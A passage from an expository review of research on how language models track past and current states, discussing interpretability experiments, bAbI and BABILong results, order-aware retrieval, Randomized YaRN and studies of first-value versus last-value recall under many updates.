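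Selecting an old belief therefore requires more than selecting a current one. This fits loosely with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that models did worse on old beliefs than on false beliefs. A model could have a working mechanism for selecting what Alice thinks now and a weaker one for selecting what she used to think. However, a slice trained to separate past from present belief tends to capture only the activity that differs between them. As Steele and colleagues acknowledge, questions about past and present beliefs may still share the activity that selects Alice's point of view.

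They also explain how this kind of separation can coexist with the transfer between contexts. In their account, paintings, beliefs and past times share a way of selecting something other than the default, while the default has its own router. They say it is still an open question whether the routers for two non-default contexts can be separated from each other.

### A switch away from reality

The shared slice might carry only a signal meaning "not the real colour", rather than select a particular context. If an object has one real colour and one alternative, this signal is enough to select the alternative, whether that is a believed colour or a past one, so it would transfer between all the contexts.

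Adding a third value would help settle this. Suppose the cup was green yesterday, Anna believes it is brown, and it is really blue. If researchers inserted the belief slice into a question that mentions neither Anna nor yesterday, the model should answer "brown" if the slice selects the believed value, but could answer either "brown" or "green" if the slice only rules out the real one.

If this simpler signal were too weak, a model would answer both past-state and false-belief questions with the real value. Latest-state errors and the matching false-belief errors would then have a common cause, although the model would still need another process to choose the right alternative when there was more than one.

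The slice may also carry some of the colour itself. Steele and colleagues note that the donor's colour can leak through the swap, which is partly why random slices change so many answers. They ruled this out for paintings in Qwen2.5-3B by giving the donor a different colour. They don't report the same check for transfer between different kinds of context. A slice that carried colour would also work there, because the value slot is shared.

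A trained slice can also change an answer without being part of the process that the model normally uses. The erasure test on OLMo-2-7B addresses this for belief and reality. The link with the past could be tested similarly, by erasing the router trained on belief and checking whether accuracy on past-state questions falls.

### Two labelled colours and a story

The sentences in the transfer experiment state both values and label each one. "Yesterday the flower was blue" gives the past value directly, without describing a change. In the story about Nadia's key, the reader has to work out from the order of Omar's moves that the key was in the coat when Nadia left.

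Steele and colleagues partly addressed this gap for belief by comparing beliefs that the text states with beliefs that the reader must infer, as in the earlier task where an observer sees only one of two painters. In models not further trained to follow instructions, a value slot trained on either kind of belief recovered 74% to 97% of its usual effect on the other. An equivalent test for the past would replace "Yesterday the cup was blue" with a story in which the cup is blue and someone paints it red.

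Stating the values directly may also make accuracy depend less on how many there are. When Steele and colleagues gave a single object up to four values in different contexts, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy stayed at 85% or higher and didn't fall steadily. In the boxes task, even the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse as changes accumulated. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but storing several values may be easier than working out which changes apply to the question.

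Another limitation is that none of the three small models in the transfer experiment reliably solved the two-painter task. Pythia's answers depended on the order of painting even more than Qwen's did, and Falcon was unreliable. Evidently, these models can have a slice that transfers between contexts and still answer badly when they have to infer a belief. Larger models answer the belief questions correctly, but Steele and colleagues didn't measure transfer between belief and the past in them.

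The kind of answer also matters, because past-state questions usually ask for a fact, while false-belief questions often ask what someone will do. In another experiment, Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that assigned blue and green objects to Anna, and red and brown ones to Ben. A slice that always changed the colour the model reported never changed its answer about who should get the object. In Falcon3-3B, the same kind of slice changed 49% of the answers about who should get the object. A model may therefore rely on partly different activity to answer "What does Nadia think the key is in?" and "Where will Nadia look?", even though the answer to both is the coat.

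Even if models use the same router for both kinds of question, their mistakes may still have the separate causes described earlier. To test this, researchers would need stories in which a model wrongly answers "bowl" to both questions. They could then copy in the belief router from a story that the model answers correctly. If both answers changed to "coat", the two errors would probably share a cause. If only the answer about Nadia's belief changed, the mistake about the past would need a separate explanation.

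## "Where was the football before the bathroom?" in short stories and long documents

The sentences used to study models' internal activity put both values side by side and label them. In a longer text, a model has to find the relevant events before ordering them. Since 2015, researchers have studied this with questions about an object that people carry from room to room, first in short stories and later in texts as long as many books.

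### Two tests of "before"

The questions come from bAbI, a set of 20 small reading tasks that Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*. Each task is meant to test one skill. A simulator moves characters around a few rooms and turns each action into a sentence. In an example from slides for ICLR (2015), a machine-learning conference, Jason takes some milk to the office, leaves it there and goes to the bathroom. The right answer to "Where is the milk now?" is "office".

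The first three tasks differ in how many supporting facts (sentences the reader has to combine) they need. Task 1 asks where a person is, which takes one fact. Task 2 asks where an object is, which takes two, such as who picked up the football and where that person is. Task 3 asks where an object was before it was in a named place, which takes three. Task 2 is a current-state question and task 3 is a past-state question, as reflected in their names in the *bAbI tasks* code, WhereIsObject and WhereWasObject.

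Task 14 is also about the past, but it tests time expressions such as "yesterday" and "this morning". A story in this style might read: "Bill went to the school this morning. Bill went to the cinema this afternoon. Yesterday Bill went to the park." The right answer to "Where was Bill before the cinema?" is the school, although the park is the last place mentioned. Nobody carries anything, so the reader only has to put one person's movements in order. In task 3, the sentences are already in order, but the reader has to infer the object's location from the movements of whoever was carrying it.

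### A football in six places

Task 3 stories use six places. The story below, written in the same style, visits all of them.

| Line | Sentence | Where the football is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mary went to the bedroom. | bedroom |
| 2 | Mary picked up the football. | bedroom |
| 3 | Mary went to the garden. | garden |
| 4 | Mary went to the bathroom. | bathroom |
| 5 | Mary put down the football. | bathroom |
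| 6 | John went to the bathroom. | bathroom |
| 7 | John picked up the football. | bathroom |
| 8 | John went to the garden. | garden |
| 9 | Mary went to the kitchen. | garden |
| 10 | Mary went to the garden. | garden |
| 11 | John went to the office. | office |
| 12 | John went to the hallway. | hallway |

The answer to "Where was the football before the garden?" is the bathroom. John went to the bathroom at line 6, picked up the football at line 7, and carried it into the garden at line 8, which was the last time it entered the garden. Those three lines are the supporting facts. Each of the other places, if given as the answer, corresponds to a different mistake.

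| Answer | How a reader could arrive at it |
|---|---|
| Bedroom | Using the football's first visit to the garden, at line 3 |
| Kitchen | Missing the change of carrier and following Mary, who reaches the garden from the kitchen |
| Office | Reading "before" as "after" |
| Hallway | Giving the football's current place, a latest-state error |
| Garden | Repeating the place in the question |

Two mistakes can also lead to the right answer. A reader who took "before" to mean "after" and used the first visit would correctly answer "bathroom".

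The bedroom is a defensible answer, since the football was there before it was ever in the garden. The scoring counts only the most recent visit, but the wording of the question doesn't include that restriction. Similarly, "before Nadia left" allows two answers because it lacks the word "just".

Many task 3 stories are simpler than this one. *BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024), the long-text version of these tasks, prints an example in which Sandra picks up a football in the office and takes it to the garden and then to the bathroom. The question is "Where was the football before the bathroom?" The football is now in the bathroom, so a model making a latest-state error would answer with the place the question rules out. "Where will Nadia look for the key?" gives no such hint that the bowl is wrong. A model could therefore do badly on task 3 without making many latest-state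 errors, or avoid them on task 3 and still make them on false-belief questions.

### From 99% to 38%

Kuratov and colleagues first gave models the stories on their own. The table shows the median accuracy across models, along with the average story length in the original tasks, as listed in *What's my model inside of?* (2024).

| Task | Question | Supporting facts | Sentences per story | Average sentences | Median accuracy |
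|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Where is a person? | 1 | 2–10 | 6 | 99% |
| 2 | Where is an object? | 2 | 2–68 | 15.5 | 64% |
| 3 | Where was an object before? | 3 | 4–320 | 51.9 | 38% |
| 5 | Who gave what to whom? | 1 | 2–126 | 20.1 | 80% |
| 7 | How many objects does someone have? | 1–10 | 2–52 | 8.7 | 28% |

These are historical results. The strongest models tested were GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most of the others were small open models from 2023 and 2024.

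Task 3 asks about the past rather than the present, but it also requires another step of reasoning than task 2, and its stories are more than three times as long on average. The fall in median accuracy from 64% to 38% may therefore not be due to the change in tense alone. Accuracy drops by a similar proportion between tasks 1 and 2, which both ask about the present. Median accuracy on task 2 is 65% of that on task 1, and on task 3 it is 59% of that on task 2.

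This comparison is rough because guessing among six places would be right about 17% of the time, and guesses raise low scores more than high ones. If we assume that models either know the answer or guess evenly, and subtract the lucky guesses, the ratios become 57% and 45%. Asking about the past may contribute to this gap, though the longer stories could also account for it.

Length isn't enough to explain the scores either, and the number of facts to combine seems to matter more, at least in short texts. Task 5 stories are longer on average than task 2 stories, yet the median score is 16 points higher. Task 7, which involves counting objects, was harder than task 3, even though its stories average fewer than nine sentences and its question is about the present.

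A better control would use the same stories for "Where is the football?" and "Where was the football before the garden?", so that both questions involve the same people, moves and irrelevant sentences. The past-state question would still need an extra step, so a second control could use "Where was John before the garden?", which is also about the past but doesn't require tracking the football.

### Hiding the story in a book

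Kuratov and colleagues lengthen the stories by inserting each story's sentences, in order, between sentences from old books. For example, "Sandra picked up the football there" might follow a remark about landscape gardening. They add book text until the input reaches a chosen length, from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million. A 128,000-token input is nearly 90,000 words long.

The irrelevant padding adds no moves of the football and no new carriers, so any loss of accuracy comes from the extra text itself. By contrast, adding more updates gives a model more earlier values to confuse, as when one item changes many times.

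Kuratov and colleagues counted accuracy above 85% as satisfactory. On task 1, most models met this standard only up to 4,000 tokens. GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B met it up to 16,000, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and a Qwen2.5 model with about 70 billion parameters met it up to 64,000. On task 2, only GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro met it without added book text, and neither did once the researchers added some. On task 3, the best scores were below 80%.

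An earlier paper by the same group, *In Search of Needles in a 11M Haystack* (2024), tested GPT-4-Turbo on the first five tasks. Without padding, the model scored nearly 100% on tasks 1, 4 and 5. It did worst on task 3, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of reasoning about past locations. Accuracy on all five tasks fell as the text grew to 128,000 tokens. However, each score came from only 25 stories, and task 3 also required more steps than the other four.

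Long texts were harder even when the question was about the present, so length can't affect only questions about earlier states. Its effect also seems to depend on something other than general ability. Kuratov and colleagues compared scores on BABILong with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and found that the correlation was highest without padding and fell to 0.455 at 64,000 tokens. Models that did well on short stories did not always do well on long texts.

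Padding can lower scores without affecting a model's reasoning. On task 1, Gemini's safety filter blocked up to 14% of the longer inputs, apparently because of the book text used as padding. Kuratov and colleagues left the blocked inputs out of their main comparison.

The task 3 prompt also has small problems. Its worked example asks where the football was before the *bedroom*, but the sample answer begins "Before the kitchen", though the place it then gives is correct. The task 1 prompt says to use a person's latest location, but the task 3 prompt has no rule about which of two visits counts. Some of the wrong answers may therefore come from a different but reasonable interpretation.

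### Models that can't look back

The boxes experiments suggested that ordinary language models may gather the relevant events only after reading the question. Kuratov and colleagues also tested models that can't do this, such as the Recurrent Memory Transformer, which reads a text in segments of 512 tokens and passes a small memory from one segment to the next. When it reaches the question at the end, the earlier segments are no longer available.

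Such a model can overwrite Mary's old location whenever she moves in task 1, but in task 3 it has to keep old locations too, because any of them could be the answer. Its memory stays the same size however many moves there are, so questions about past states should strain it more than questions about the current state. After training on each task separately, these small models did far better than much larger ones without such training. Even so, Kuratov and colleagues found that another small model, Mamba, had the advantage on task 3, and they connected this with the number of facts the task requires.

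The earlier paper also describes a version that saves the memory after every segment and can retrieve old copies. This resembles Textual Time Travel's snapshots, except that the model learns which copies to use instead of following a rule about who left the room. The paper reports that the saved copies helped on very long texts. But it examines the memory's contents and use only for task 1, so we don't know whether the model retrieves a copy from the right moment when a question is about the past.

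### What a search by similarity leaves out

Many systems handle long documents with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a retriever finds the passages most similar to the question and the language model answers from those. On tasks 2 and 3, this method did worse than random guessing.

The story about the garden shows why. Only lines 2, 5 and 7 mention the football, and none of them mentions a place. The garden appears only in lines 3, 8 and 10, which don't mention the football. The right answer appears only in lines 4 and 6, where Mary and John go to the bathroom. Those lines have almost nothing in common with "Where was the football before the garden?", so a search by similarity will probably miss them.

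Even when the search finds the right sentences, it may return them in order of similarity instead of their original order. A model that receives "John went to the garden" before "John went to the bathroom" then can't tell which move came first. Kuratov and colleagues identified both problems, missing sentences and lost order, in tests with Llama 3. Both also affect questions about the current state, because locating the football now requires finding its carrier's latest move and knowing that it was the latest.

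Hu and Ji (2026), in *S2LMR*, built a retriever that uses order. It finds one sentence at a time, adds it to the question and searches again. In one of their examples, the question is "Where was the apple before the bathroom?" and the text has been divided into numbered chunks. The retriever has to find these three:

1. Chunk 48: John discards the apple.
2. Chunk 31: John goes to the bathroom.
3. Chunk 27: John goes to the office.

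The search works backwards through the story, and the last chunk gives the answer. At each step, the retriever scores the remaining chunks by their meaning and by their position relative to those it has already found. If a candidate at position *j* lies between two retrieved chunks at positions *a* and *b*, with *k* retrieved chunks before it, its relative position is

p = Δ × [k + 0.9 × (j − a)/(b − a)],

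where Δ is a fixed step size. For candidates before the first retrieved chunk, *a* is 0, and for those after the last one, *b* is one more than the total number of chunks. Once the retriever has found chunk 48, chunk 31 gets a position of about 0.58Δ. All the chunks before 48 have positions below 0.9Δ, and all those after it are above Δ. The retriever can therefore learn to look earlier when the question contains "before".

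Hu and Ji gave a trained retriever the correct earlier chunks at each of three steps. Without information about position, it still ranked the right chunk first at all three steps in only 8.5% of stories. With position information, it did so in 98–99%. Position mattered because sentences such as "John went to the office" and "John went to the kitchen" are about equally similar to the question, regardless of which one is needed to answer it.

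Without position information, the first step failed in about 67% of stories with 10 chunks and about 66% with 6,400, an exception to the general decline in performance with length. The retriever could already mistake one bAbI sentence for another in a very short text, and adding book text hardly made this more likely.

*S2LMR* found all three supporting sentences in more than 95% of cases, even in texts of 10 million tokens. This figure measures only retrieval, since a separate language model has to give the answer. Hu and Ji trained the retriever on task 3 with the supporting sentences marked. Task 3 asks only about "before", so the retriever could have learned to always search backwards. Adding questions about "after" would show whether it responds to which word is used.

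### Two visits to the garden

In *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026) also tested the case in which an object enters the named place twice, selecting up to 305 such task 3 stories at each text length. In their example, a football enters the garden first from the bedroom and later from the bathroom, and only the bathroom counts as correct.

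Randomized YaRN addresses a general difficulty with long texts. A language model attaches a code to each token to represent its position. If the model learns a task only from short texts, it isn't trained on the codes that occur far into a long text. An existing technique called YaRN rescales the codes so that they cover longer texts. Randomized YaRN also trains the model on short texts whose tokens have position numbers sampled from a much wider range. These numbers still increase from one token to the next, but with gaps, and the range widens as training continues.

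The researchers trained models on 4,000 examples of up to about 8,000 tokens and tested them on texts of up to 128,000. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | No padding | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 21.0% | 23.9% | 18.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.4% | 93.1% | 88.9% | 63.0% |
| Fine-tuning with YaRN | 87.2% | 89.5% | 86.2% | 67.2% |
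| Randomized YaRN | 89.5% | 93.8% | 93.4% | 83.9% |

The untrained model's scores barely change with length, but only because they are so low to begin with. Guessing at random among the five places not named in the question would give 20%. If the model had always used the first visit, it would have scored close to zero, so a different interpretation of "before" doesn't fully explain its errors. Some correct answers may also have been marked wrong because they weren't in the expected form.

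Training on a few thousand examples raised accuracy on unpadded stories to around 90%. A model with 7 billion parameters can evidently learn to answer this past-state question, including the convention about repeated visits. The improvement doesn't show what the model had been missing, because training could have taught it to track whoever was carrying the football, use the latest visit or give a one-word answer.

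The lower rows show the effect of length more clearly. Between no padding and 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 20 points after fine-tuning with YaRN but by less than 6 after Randomized YaRN. Because the question and the kind of story were the same, much of the decline must have come from how the model handled distant positions. The difference was similar but smaller for Qwen3-14B, which fell from 98.0% to 81.6% with YaRN and from 93.1% to 87.5% with Randomized YaRN.

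Mehta and colleagues found a similar benefit on a task without changes of state, in which a model has to reproduce one of several similar replies from a long conversation. On texts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B scored 31.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 68.8% after Randomized YaRN. Hu and Ji found that numbering chunks by their absolute position worked near the training length but was much less accurate beyond it. Both results suggest that unfamiliar positions cause some of the errors in long texts, whether the question is about the past or the present.

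### Newer models and uncounted answers

Mehta and colleagues say that even frontier models have not saturated task 3, but they give no scores for such models. No scores on the task appear to have been published for the leading models of 2026. The best older scores are below 80%, but we can't infer from them how the 2026 models would do.

Some models released since then still lose accuracy in long texts. In *Oolong* (2025), a benchmark that requires combining information from across a text, GPT-5 fell from 85.6% at 8,000 tokens to 46.4% at 128,000, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 90.9% to 62.4%. A longer text in *Oolong* contains more information to combine, whereas BABILong's padding can be ignored, so a model could do badly on *Oolong* and still do well on BABILong.

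The published results also don't show how accuracy on task 3 depends on the number of events. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) describes the bAbI tasks as getting harder with more statements before the question. But Kuratov and colleagues give one median for stories of 4 to 320 sentences, so the 38% could combine good scores on short stories with very poor ones on long stories. Even a breakdown by number of sentences would mix two effects, because many sentences are about people who never touch the object. Counting how often the object moved would be more informative.

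These papers also don't report which wrong places the models named. Guo and colleagues counted errors on BABILong, but they were looking for stale-value errors, so their count doesn't show how often models gave the latest place when asked about an earlier one.

Researchers could find out without new tests, because Kuratov and colleagues have released the answers from every model they tested. They could take the stories in which the object later left the named place, and compare how often the models gave its latest location with how often they gave each of the other wrong locations. The extra text would be making models less accurate in general if the latest location's share of the errors stayed the same as the padding increased, and especially prone to giving the latest location if that share grew.

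## Recalling the first value after many updates

The effect of the number of changes is easier to study with lists of updates than with BABILong's stories, because an experimenter can set exactly how often each value changes. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave models lists in which 46 things each took up to 300 different values, and asked for either the first value or the last. On average, the models recalled the first of 50 values very well and the first of 300 badly. When they named a wrong value, they don't seem to have favored the latest one.

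### Two lists of word pairs

Psychologists have long used word pairs to study memory for replaced values. In the AB-AC design, people learn a list of pairs, such as *train–apple* (A–B), and then a second list that gives the same cues new partners, such as *train–candle* (A–C). The experimenter later gives a cue and asks for one of its partners.

In this example, retroactive interference means that learning *candle* makes *apple* harder to recall, and proactive interference means that learning *apple* makes *candle* harder to recall. Measuring either one requires a comparison group that learned only the list being tested, because people forget some words even when they learn only one list.

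According to Chattaraj and Raj, retroactive interference is usually stronger than proactive interference when people take the test immediately, although extra practice on the first list can reverse this. Memory researchers distinguish two causes of forgetting. New learning may overwrite a memory before it has stabilized, or the memory may survive but other memories may interfere with recalling it.

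In the story about Nadia's key, retroactive interference can affect the answer to "Where was the key at the start?", and proactive interference can affect the answer to "Where is the key now?" Retroactive interference can cause a latest-state error, but it can also lead a model to name a middle value or give no answer. A low score on first values therefore doesn't show that models are giving the latest value instead.

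### The first of 300 values

Chattaraj and Raj used 46 categories, such as visual art and musical instruments. The text might give "visual art: impressionism" and later "visual art: baroque". Each category took N values in turn, and they shuffled the updates so that no category changed twice in a row. Both questions followed the same text, so differences in the text can't explain a difference between the two scores.

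For each N, the study ran at least five sessions with freshly drawn values, continuing until the average was stable or a limit was reached. Of the 54 models tested, 39 produced results at every N.

| Values per category (N) | Pairs in the text | Average accuracy on the first value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 138 | 93.9% |
| 50 | 2,300 | 96.0% |
| 100 | 4,600 | 72.9% |
| 200 | 9,200 | 45.5% |
| 300 | 13,800 | 24.6% |

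Average accuracy on the last value fell from 94% at N = 3 to 3% at N = 300.

The small rise in first-value accuracy between N = 3 and N = 50 may come from a single model. Llama-3.2-3B scored 0% at N = 3, while the other 38 models averaged about 96.4%. But it scored 76% at N = 300, where finding the first value should be harder, so the zero probably has more to do with how it wrote its answers than with memory.

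Up to 49 later values (N = 50) hardly affected recall of the first. This makes it unlikely that the number of changes caused the low scores on old beliefs in DToM-Track, although the models tested there were different.

### One score for the whole curve

To summarize each model's results, Chattaraj and Raj calculated an endurance score, which is the area under the curve of accuracy against N:

endurance = ∫ A(N) d(log₁₀(N + 1)), from N = 3 to N = 300,

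where A(N) is accuracy in percentage points. The logarithm means that a rise from 3 to 30 values counts for about as much as a rise from 30 to 300. A perfect model would score 100 × (log₁₀ 301 − log₁₀ 4), or about 188. Nearly 60% of that comes from N = 50 or below, where most models recalled the first value easily.

All 39 models had a higher endurance score for first values than for last values, by an average of 69.5 points. Humans usually show the reverse pattern. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that the models' pattern results from how transformers, the type of network behind all 39 models, process text. Each token can draw on the tokens before it, so the earliest ones can influence everything that follows.

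However, the gap varies a lot between developers. The published scores give an average gap of 17 points for the seven Claude models and 81 points for the other 32 models. Since all of them are transformers, the basic design alone can't explain the gap.

Some individual scores are also hard to believe. Two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-5, have the same first-value endurance score of 186.4, but at N = 300 o1 scored 100% and GPT-5 scored 38%. The area is usually calculated by joining the measured points with straight lines, which fits the averages reported for all 39 models. By that method, GPT-5 could score at most 182, even if it was perfect up to N = 200. Either its endurance score or its accuracy at N = 300 must be wrong, unless the researchers calculated its score differently.

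The last-value score for o1 is even stranger, at 22.0. A model would get exactly this score by answering every question correctly at N = 3 and none at N = 10 or above. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, has the same score. Other patterns of answers could add up to 22.0, but it would be very odd for a model to recall the first of 300 values perfectly and be unable to give the last of ten. Chattaraj and Raj conclude that models trained to reason before answering are better at recalling early values but no better at recalling recent ones. It is at least as likely that these models misinterpreted the last-value question, or that the scoring program parsed their answers incorrectly.

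The scores from individual sessions raise the same concern. At N = 200 and above, last-value accuracy tended to be either over 85% or under 5%. When a model gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, the cause probably affects its whole reply. Chattaraj and Raj propose that the model's attention commits to either early or recent values, but a formatting error could have the same effect. They also excluded sessions in which they could extract answers for fewer than half the categories, which may have removed some of the worst replies.

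### Does size help only with the first value?

Model size accounted for 49% of the variation in first-value endurance but only a statistically insignificant 6% in last-value endurance. Chattaraj and Raj infer that the two questions depend on different processes. They propose that a larger network has more room to store the first value separately from later ones, but that giving the last value requires selecting it from competing values, which size doesn't help with.

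Companies don't publish the sizes of many of these models, so Chattaraj and Raj had to estimate them. They give GPT-4.1-nano the same 1.76 trillion parameters as GPT-4.1, even though it is the smallest model in its family. They also report an average first-value endurance of 142.8 for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, but the five such models in their list average 125, and none scored above 130.7. The effect of size may therefore be larger than they say.

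The Llama 3 models are a better test, since Meta does publish their sizes.

| Model | First-value endurance | Last-value endurance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 126.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 113.6 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128.3 | 57.1 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 138.4 | 47.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 134.6 | 87.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 138.7 | 100.3 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 134.6 | 87.1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 141.7 | 57.2 |

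In this family, larger models did better on both questions, and the improvement was much greater for the last value, although the largest model is an exception. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) also found that larger models were better at recalling the last value. It used the same kind of list and based its statistical analysis on open models to avoid guessing at sizes. The claim that size helps only with first values is therefore doubtful. Neither study found that models that accept longer texts did better.

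### Which wrong values the models named

Chattaraj and Raj classified 5,409 wrong answers to first-value questions and 9,753 wrong answers to last-value questions, from all 54 models.

| Type of error | First-value questions | Last-value questions |
|---|---|---|
| No value given | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value from the same category | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| Nearly the right value | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| A value that was never in the text | 0.9% | 0.2% |
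| A value from another category | 0.6% | 0.7% |

The paper calls the first kind of failure passive and the second active, but the two columns aren't very different. In both, models usually gave either no value or a wrong value from the right category. The errors may also be only a sample. If each session asked about all 46 categories, the 39 models would have made over 6,700 first-value errors at N = 300 alone.

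In half of the first-value errors, the model named no value, so it can't have been answering with the latest state. In another 46%, it named a different value from the sequence. At N = 3, the average position of these values was 0.72, on a scale where higher numbers are later. Chattaraj and Raj interpret this as a bias toward late values.

Whether it is one depends on what an even spread would look like. The study doesn't define its position scale, but of the simplest possibilities, only one is compatible with both figures it reports for last-value errors, 0.72 and 0.12. That scale numbers the values from 0 to N − 1 and gives value *i* the position *i*/(N − 1), so three values would have positions 0, 0.5 and 1.

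A wrong answer to a first-value question can't be at position 0, because that would be correct. If errors fell evenly on the remaining values, their average position would be

[1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)] / (N − 1)² = N / [2(N − 1)].

If models chose evenly among the wrong values, the average position of their errors would be 0.75 at N = 3 and 0.502 at N = 300. The reported averages were 0.72 at N = 3 and about 0.51 when there were many values, so the apparent bias toward late values is what we would expect from even choice. At N = 3, an average of 0.72 means that 44% of the errors named the latest value and 56% named the middle one.

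With hundreds of values, the average position of the errors can hide how often models named the latest value. At N = 300, if about 2% of the errors named the latest value and the rest were evenly spread, the average would be 0.51. That 2% would be several times the 0.3% expected by chance, but still a very small share of the errors. The share could be larger if other errors leaned toward early values. Counting the errors that named the latest value would show its actual share.

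The same calculation does show a bias in the last-value errors. An even spread at N = 3 would give an average of 0.25, and the reported 0.12 means that about three quarters of these errors named the first value. (Chattaraj and Raj also say that 14% of errors returned the very first value, but this must describe some other set of errors, since it would put the average at 0.43.)

Two other studies conflict with this. When Guo and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a variable with two old values and a current one, it answered with an old value 54 times, always the more recent of the two. Wang and Sun likewise found that when there were few updates, wrong answers were usually values from just before the last one. As updates accumulated, the errors shifted toward much earlier values. Models also increasingly gave values that had never appeared in the text, which hardly ever happened in Chattaraj and Raj's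 tests. Which old value a model tends to give seems to depend on how the list is laid out and how many values it contains.

### More changes or a longer text

At N = 300 the text contains 13,800 pairs, a hundred times as many as at N = 3. This adds many more values that the model could confuse with the first one, and it also puts the first value much farther from the question. Padding lowered accuracy in BABILong even though it added no moves, so distance could account for part of the decline here.

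Wang and Sun tested how well models recalled the last value as the number of values per category rose from 3 to 400. Each doubling of that number lowered accuracy by about the same number of points. The largest models still did fairly well at 400 values, while accuracy fell to zero for all but one of the medium-sized models. In people, recall of the latest value tends to stop falling after a certain amount of interference. Telling the models to forget earlier values or focus on the latest ones made little difference.

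To separate interference from length, Wang and Sun then kept the text the same and changed only how many categories they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to give the last value for two categories, but its accuracy fell below 5% when it had to do so for all 46, a drop that text length can't explain. This also suggests that some of the low scores in Chattaraj and Raj's study may come from asking for so many answers at once.

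Guo and colleagues reassigned one variable several times among unrelated lines and asked Qwen2.5-7B for the variable's current value. They varied the number of updates and the length of the text separately.

| Old values | 20 lines | 40 lines | 80 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 85% | 70% |
| 8 | 51% | 45% | 38% |

Increasing the number of old values from two to eight lowered accuracy by 32 to 40 points, while making the text four times as long lowered it by 13 to 21. In texts of the same length where the variable had no old values, the model answered every question correctly. So the updates caused the errors, and the extra length made them more frequent.

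Chattaraj and Raj have no such control for the first value. They could keep the text the same length but rename the categories in the later updates, so that "visual art: impressionism" would be followed by thousands of pairs with no other value for visual art. If models still failed to recall impressionism, the cause would be the length of the text.

The effect of each change also depends on whether it builds on the previous one. A model can read the last value in a list without looking at the others. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) tested changes that build on one another. Three people stand in a line and swap places up to ten times, and the model has to say whether one is now to the left or right of another. Guessing would be right half the time. GPT-3.5 fell from 95% with no swaps to 54% after one. Llama 3 70B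 fell from 100% to 54% after two, but stayed above 70% throughout when it wrote out its reasoning. GPT-4o was almost always right even after ten.

In a task like this, the initial arrangement is the only one the text states, so a question about it would be easy no matter how many swaps followed. A question about the arrangement before the last swap would take nearly as much work as one about the final arrangement.

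### Newer models and the last value

The models in Chattaraj and Raj's study date from 2025 or earlier. Guo and colleagues tested some newer models on conversations in which an identifier, such as a meeting room, had 256 values before its current one. GPT-4o gave the current value in 3 or 4 of 36 conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 gave it in all 36, and DeepSeek V4 Pro gave it in 34.

GPT-5 therefore had a perfect score in this test, whereas its last-value endurance score in Chattaraj and Raj's study was 99.2, little more than half the maximum. Guo and colleagues asked about one identifier at a time, let GPT-5 reason at length before answering, and used conversations of 384 exchanges instead of thousands of pairs. Current models can evidently handle hundreds of updates to one value under these conditions, though some still give stale values in more complicated logs. Guo and colleagues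 didn't ask for the first value, so their results don't show whether newer models would also recall it better.

### Why the first value is a special case

People tend to remember the first and last items in a list better than those in the middle, a pattern *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the serial position effect. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) found the same pattern in Falcon Mamba 7B, which isn't a transformer, so any advantage early items have can't be due only to transformer attention.

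The layout of the lists may have made first values even easier to recall. Chattaraj and Raj describe each text as 46 initial pairs plus the updates, which suggests that all the first values came together at the beginning. If so, a model could answer every first-value question by copying from the first 46 pairs. With a random shuffle of the updates, the final 46 pairs would include the last value for only about 64% of the categories. The other last values would be farther back, among values that had since been replaced. Last-value questions would then require more searching, which would explain part of the gap between the two scores.

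The most useful question for comparison with false beliefs would be about the value immediately before the last. The answer to "What was visual art just before its current value?" is always close to a tempting wrong answer, like the coat and the bowl in the story about Nadia. The question also can't be answered by copying from the start of the text. Neither Chattaraj and Raj nor Wang and Sun asked it. If models tend to give the latest value by mistake, this question should show that better than a question about the first value.

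Some newer benchmarks could include such questions with little extra work. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) has sample problems in which instructions copy numbers between spreadsheet cells, and the model gives the final contents. One cell holds 8, then 38, then 10, so the model could also be asked, using the same text, what that cell held before the last copy.

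*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) comes closer. It gives a model a program and asks for the values of certain variables either at a point inside a loop or after the loop ends. Both questions use the same program and input, and at least one value must differ between the two points. A model that gave the final values for the earlier point would make a latest-state error. But the text never states these values, so a wrong answer could also come from a mistake in working through the program.

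Some proposed remedies for proactive interference could make earlier values harder to recall. *Learning to Forget* (Xie, 2026) adds a component that detects when a new value has replaced an old one and gives the old one a retention score *r* between 0 and 1. The model adds 5 × ln(*r*) to the old value's attention score, which multiplies its weight by *r*⁵ before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. At *r* = 0.01, this reduces the weight by a factor of ten billion. In a model with only 793,000 parameters, the method raised accuracy on the current value to 97% after ten updates, while five alternative methods stayed below 18%. A model that suppressed every replaced value this strongly would have great difficulty recalling the first one.

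## What a record said before it was amended

Most of the updates discussed so far describe a real change, such as someone moving a key or changing their mind. People also amend records because an entry was wrong, and this makes questions about the past ambiguous.

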